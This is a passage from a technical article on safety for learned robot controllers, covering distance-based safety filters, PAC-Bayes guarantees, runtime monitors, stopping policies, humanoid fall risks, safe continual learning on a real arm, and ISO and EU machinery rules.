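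Earlier learned filters were trained only on yes-or-no collision labels, so they learned nothing from near misses. In simulated tests across five settings, a filter based on distance reduced safety violations by 26% to 54% compared with these filters.

Training and deployment had three stages:

1. In the stage called Sim, both policies learned in 500 simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture and randomly tilted cameras. The backup policy chose half of the actions at first. The program gradually handed control to the performance policy and activated the filter more often.
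2. In the stage called Lab, the program adjusted the performance policy in 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts, keeping the filter on throughout. Hsu and colleagues intend this stage for controlled real sites such as test tracks, but their own Lab was also simulated.
3. In the stage called Real, a Ghost Spirit four-legged robot ran the result in a university building without further training.

The performance policy receives a random list of numbers, drawn once per run, and different lists lead to different routes around the furniture. Lab training leaves the network's weights alone and changes only the probability distribution of these lists, from P₀ to P. This allows a statistical guarantee from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds performance in new environments using results from a sample of them. With probability at least 1 − δ,

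expected score ≥ average Lab score − √( [KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)] / 2N )

where N is the number of Lab rooms and KL(P‖P₀) measures how far Lab training moved the distribution. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the formula subtracts at least 6.6 percentage points, even if Lab training changed nothing. With 100 rooms it subtracts at least 19.5. Hsu and colleagues used a slightly tighter version.

| Outcome | Guaranteed average | New simulated rooms | Real robot, 30 runs |
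|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target without a collision | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| Had no collision | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |

The policy with the filter was guaranteed to avoid collisions in at least 70.8% of runs, and it avoided them in 26 of 30 runs on the real robot. A comparable policy without the filter had a guarantee of 30.4% and avoided collisions in 13 of 30 real runs. Even with the filter, the guarantee still permits collisions in up to 29% of runs.

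The guarantee covers new rooms drawn from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. Since the Lab was simulated, the guarantee doesn't strictly cover a real building. Hsu and colleagues tried to reduce the difference between the simulation and reality by using realistic room models and measurements of the robot, and they argue that such a guarantee remains useful if conditions shift slightly.

They also say that the real runs validate the guarantee. The results are consistent with it, but by the calculation used for other robot trials, four collisions in 30 runs are also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 28%. The runs also covered only ten rooms, with three runs in each.

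### When the filter causes the problem

The filter can also prevent the robot from completing its task. In one of the ten real rooms, the backup policy kept turning the robot away from the centre, and the robot failed to reach the target in all three runs. Reducing the required gap from 0.10 to 0.05 allowed it to get there.

More caution didn't always help in simulation either. The robot succeeded 67.8% of the time with a required gap of 0.05, 78.6% with 0.10 and 76.2% with 0.15. How well a replacement action works depends on the backup policy that supplies it. In one run with the largest gap, the backup policy steered the robot away from the target and into a tight space beside a wall, then failed to get it out.

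The two policies and the safety network also received the same camera images. If glare hides a glass door, the performance policy may walk towards it while the safety network predicts plenty of room. A separate sensor, such as a bumper or a laser scanner, would reduce the chance that one fault disables both the policy and its protection, although laser scanners can also miss glass.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

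A runtime monitor can make a filter with the wrong braking rate less dangerous by warning the robot that the floor is unusual. The monitor compares sensor readings with the values expected from training and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The robot can then slow down, ask for help or switch to a fallback controller.

Suppose the monitor has the friction values of the two simulated floors, 0.8 and 0.3, and the robot steps onto a floor with friction of 0.2. The foot slips at a push of 0.3, which would not happen on either simulated floor, so the monitor can flag the floor as unfamiliar. But it can do so only after the slip, and on an icy staircase the first slip may make the robot fall.

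False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that checks 50 times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 would stop the robot about once every 200 seconds. Reducing this to one false alarm a day requires a rate of about one in 4.3 million checks, if the checks are independent. Waiting for several suspicious readings in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response to real ones.

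A monitor also can't react to something its inputs don't include. For example, a monitor that reads only joint angles won't detect that an arm is moving towards a person, because the angles remain normal until contact. Disagreement between simulators, which SPiDR uses as a penalty in training, could serve as an alarm during operation, but it would miss errors that all the simulators share.

Kim and colleagues list uncertainty-triggered intervention among the immature parts of the field. In a related criticism, Hsu and colleagues say that monitors that learn what counts as new from yes-or-no labels may need a lot of training data and still fail in surroundings unlike those in the data.

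### Policies that stop

Goel and colleagues (2026) propose policies that stop when other policies that fit the same demonstrations disagree about what to do. Such a policy must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new environment it must do almost as well as the expert until it stops. A policy that always stopped would meet the second requirement but make the robot useless.

Checking every policy that fits the demonstrations could take too long, but checking a small number is enough. Suppose the expert's policy and K comparison policies are all drawn at random from the same pool. By symmetry, the expert's policy is the first to disagree with the robot's in at most 1 in K + 1 cases. With 99 comparison policies, a robot that stops as soon as one of them disagrees with its own policy would therefore continue past the point where it departs from the expert in at most 1% of cases.

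The real expert isn't a random draw, so Goel and colleagues use game theory to obtain a similar result for any expert whose policy is in the pool. The number of comparison policies doesn't depend on the length of the task. But the method needs recordings from the new environment, which a team may not have when a floor is unexpectedly oily.

Goel and colleagues prove a set of theorems but don't demonstrate them on hardware. They illustrate them with a self-driving car that pulls over in a blizzard, but the guarantee doesn't cover the manoeuvre of pulling over on an icy road.

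### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An industrial arm with brakes can usually stop and hold its position when it loses power, but a humanoid falls because it needs its motors to keep correcting its balance.

A rough calculation shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a rigid pendulum standing on its feet, with its mass concentrated at height L. From a small lean θ₀, the lean after t seconds is approximately

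θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t √(g/L))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If L is 0.8 metres and the robot leans by 3 degrees when the power fails, it reaches 30 degrees in about 0.85 seconds. A real robot's knees may buckle sooner.

If the robot weighs 35 kg, lowering its centre of mass by 0.8 metres releases about 275 joules, compared with 10 joules for the cup-carrying arm at top speed. Not all of that energy would go into a person nearby, but an emergency stop that drops the robot onto someone can do more harm than the movement it interrupted.

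A fallback controller can instead make the robot step to regain its balance, then crouch or lie down before the motors switch off. This requires power, working joints, free space, enough time and a controller that works under the conditions that caused the alarm. If a monitor detects an oily floor, for example, the crouching movement has to work on that floor. A fallback policy trained in the same simulator may also share the original policy's errors.

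Engineers can reduce the danger by keeping people further away or by making the robot crouch before it is badly off balance. Neither measure helps much against a sudden motor failure in a crowd. It also matters which protective layer takes priority, because a force limit that cuts motor torque during a recovery step can prevent the robot from regaining its balance.

### Learning on the real robot

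A robot can continue to learn when conditions change, instead of stopping. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues tested this on a real KUKA arm in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). They first trained a policy in simulation with wide randomisation and a limit on average cost, then continued training it on the robot with a limit ten times stricter.

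New training can erase what the policy learned in simulation. To prevent this, the program estimates how important each of the network's weights was to the original policy, and adds a penalty of

(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w̃ᵢ)²

to the training loss. Here w̃ᵢ is a weight after simulation, wᵢ is its current value, Fᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Unimportant weights can change freely, while important ones stay close to their original values.

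The first task was to move the end of the arm to a target and hold it there, using two joints. The robot practised on four targets in turn, with 100 attempts at each. An attempt ended early if a joint reached a software limit. When the program continued to optimise only the reward, the arm learned to move faster, overshot the targets and ran into those limits. When the program also applied the cost limit, the arm approached more slowly and stayed within the cost limit on average.

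Without the penalty on weight changes, the policy adapted faster to each new target but performed worse on the others. Only the full method improved the combined score for reward and cost across all four targets.

In the second task, the arm had to guide a gripper to a box on a stand. After 100 practice attempts with the box in one position, grasp success on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost fell to zero. Josifovski and colleagues report results over five training seeds, and every success rate is a multiple of 20%, which suggests one test per seed. If so, the number of successful grasps rose from one to three out of five.

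The learning was reasonably safe partly because simpler protections surrounded it. In the first task, the arm could turn each joint at no more than 20 degrees per second. In the second, the software limits were set 10 degrees inside the mechanical limits, and the arm was stopped if it collided with something. These results don't show that a humanoid could adapt safely, because it can fall while trying new movements before it learns anything from the cost signal.

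The method also assumes that any changes stay within the randomised range, and it cannot detect when they don't. Josifovski and colleagues plan to add this detection.

### What the rules require

Safety standards for machines usually begin with the hazards and the protective functions that reduce them, not with the controller's success rate. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation with other equipment.

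ISO 10218 requires a risk assessment and evidence that protective functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, work as specified. A learned policy's high success rate, in simulation or on a real robot, doesn't provide that evidence. The policy can choose an arm's movements while separate safety-rated hardware enforces the limits. The standard is not written specifically for learned controllers, and training with domain randomisation doesn't replace any of its requirements.

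Robots that balance fit poorly into the existing standards. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for a new one. The proposal notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots with actively controlled stability, and that ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't apply in industrial settings.

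The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. According to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms that travel on the ground in an industrial environment. It was a working draft in June 2025 and a committee draft by June 2026, so experts were still reviewing its requirements.

In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which would put publication in about mid-2028. Novanta describes designing safety systems for machines that can lose stability as a unique challenge, and the standard will have to define a safe stop for them. Until its text is final, manufacturers can't know exactly what evidence it will require, or how it will treat learned controllers and simulated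 tests.

Even the finished standard would leave out many robots. DIN lists a European version, begun in January 2026, that doesn't cover hazards related to extreme climates, underground use or explosive environments, among others. Public shows and streets, where the humanoid incidents in Xinjiang and Macau took place, would also fall outside the standard because they are not industrial environments.

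The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is binding law and is due to apply from January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks, document how the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements and declare that it complies. An independent body must take part in the assessment if a machine-learning system with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function.

Whether this rule applies depends on what the learned component does. A network that only chooses how to walk may not count as ensuring a safety function, while a learned filter like the one Hsu and colleagues built clearly has that purpose. It is less clear whether a network counts as self-evolving if its weights stay fixed after training. A filter that kept learning on the robot, as Josifovski and colleagues' policy does, would fit that term more easily.

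The regulation doesn't set a number of simulated or real trials that a learned controller has to pass. Simulated tests can support a manufacturer's case, but the manufacturer still has to show that the actual machine meets the requirements. The regulation is due to apply about a year and a half before the dedicated standard for balancing robots is likely to appear, so manufacturers of these robots will have to make their case without it.
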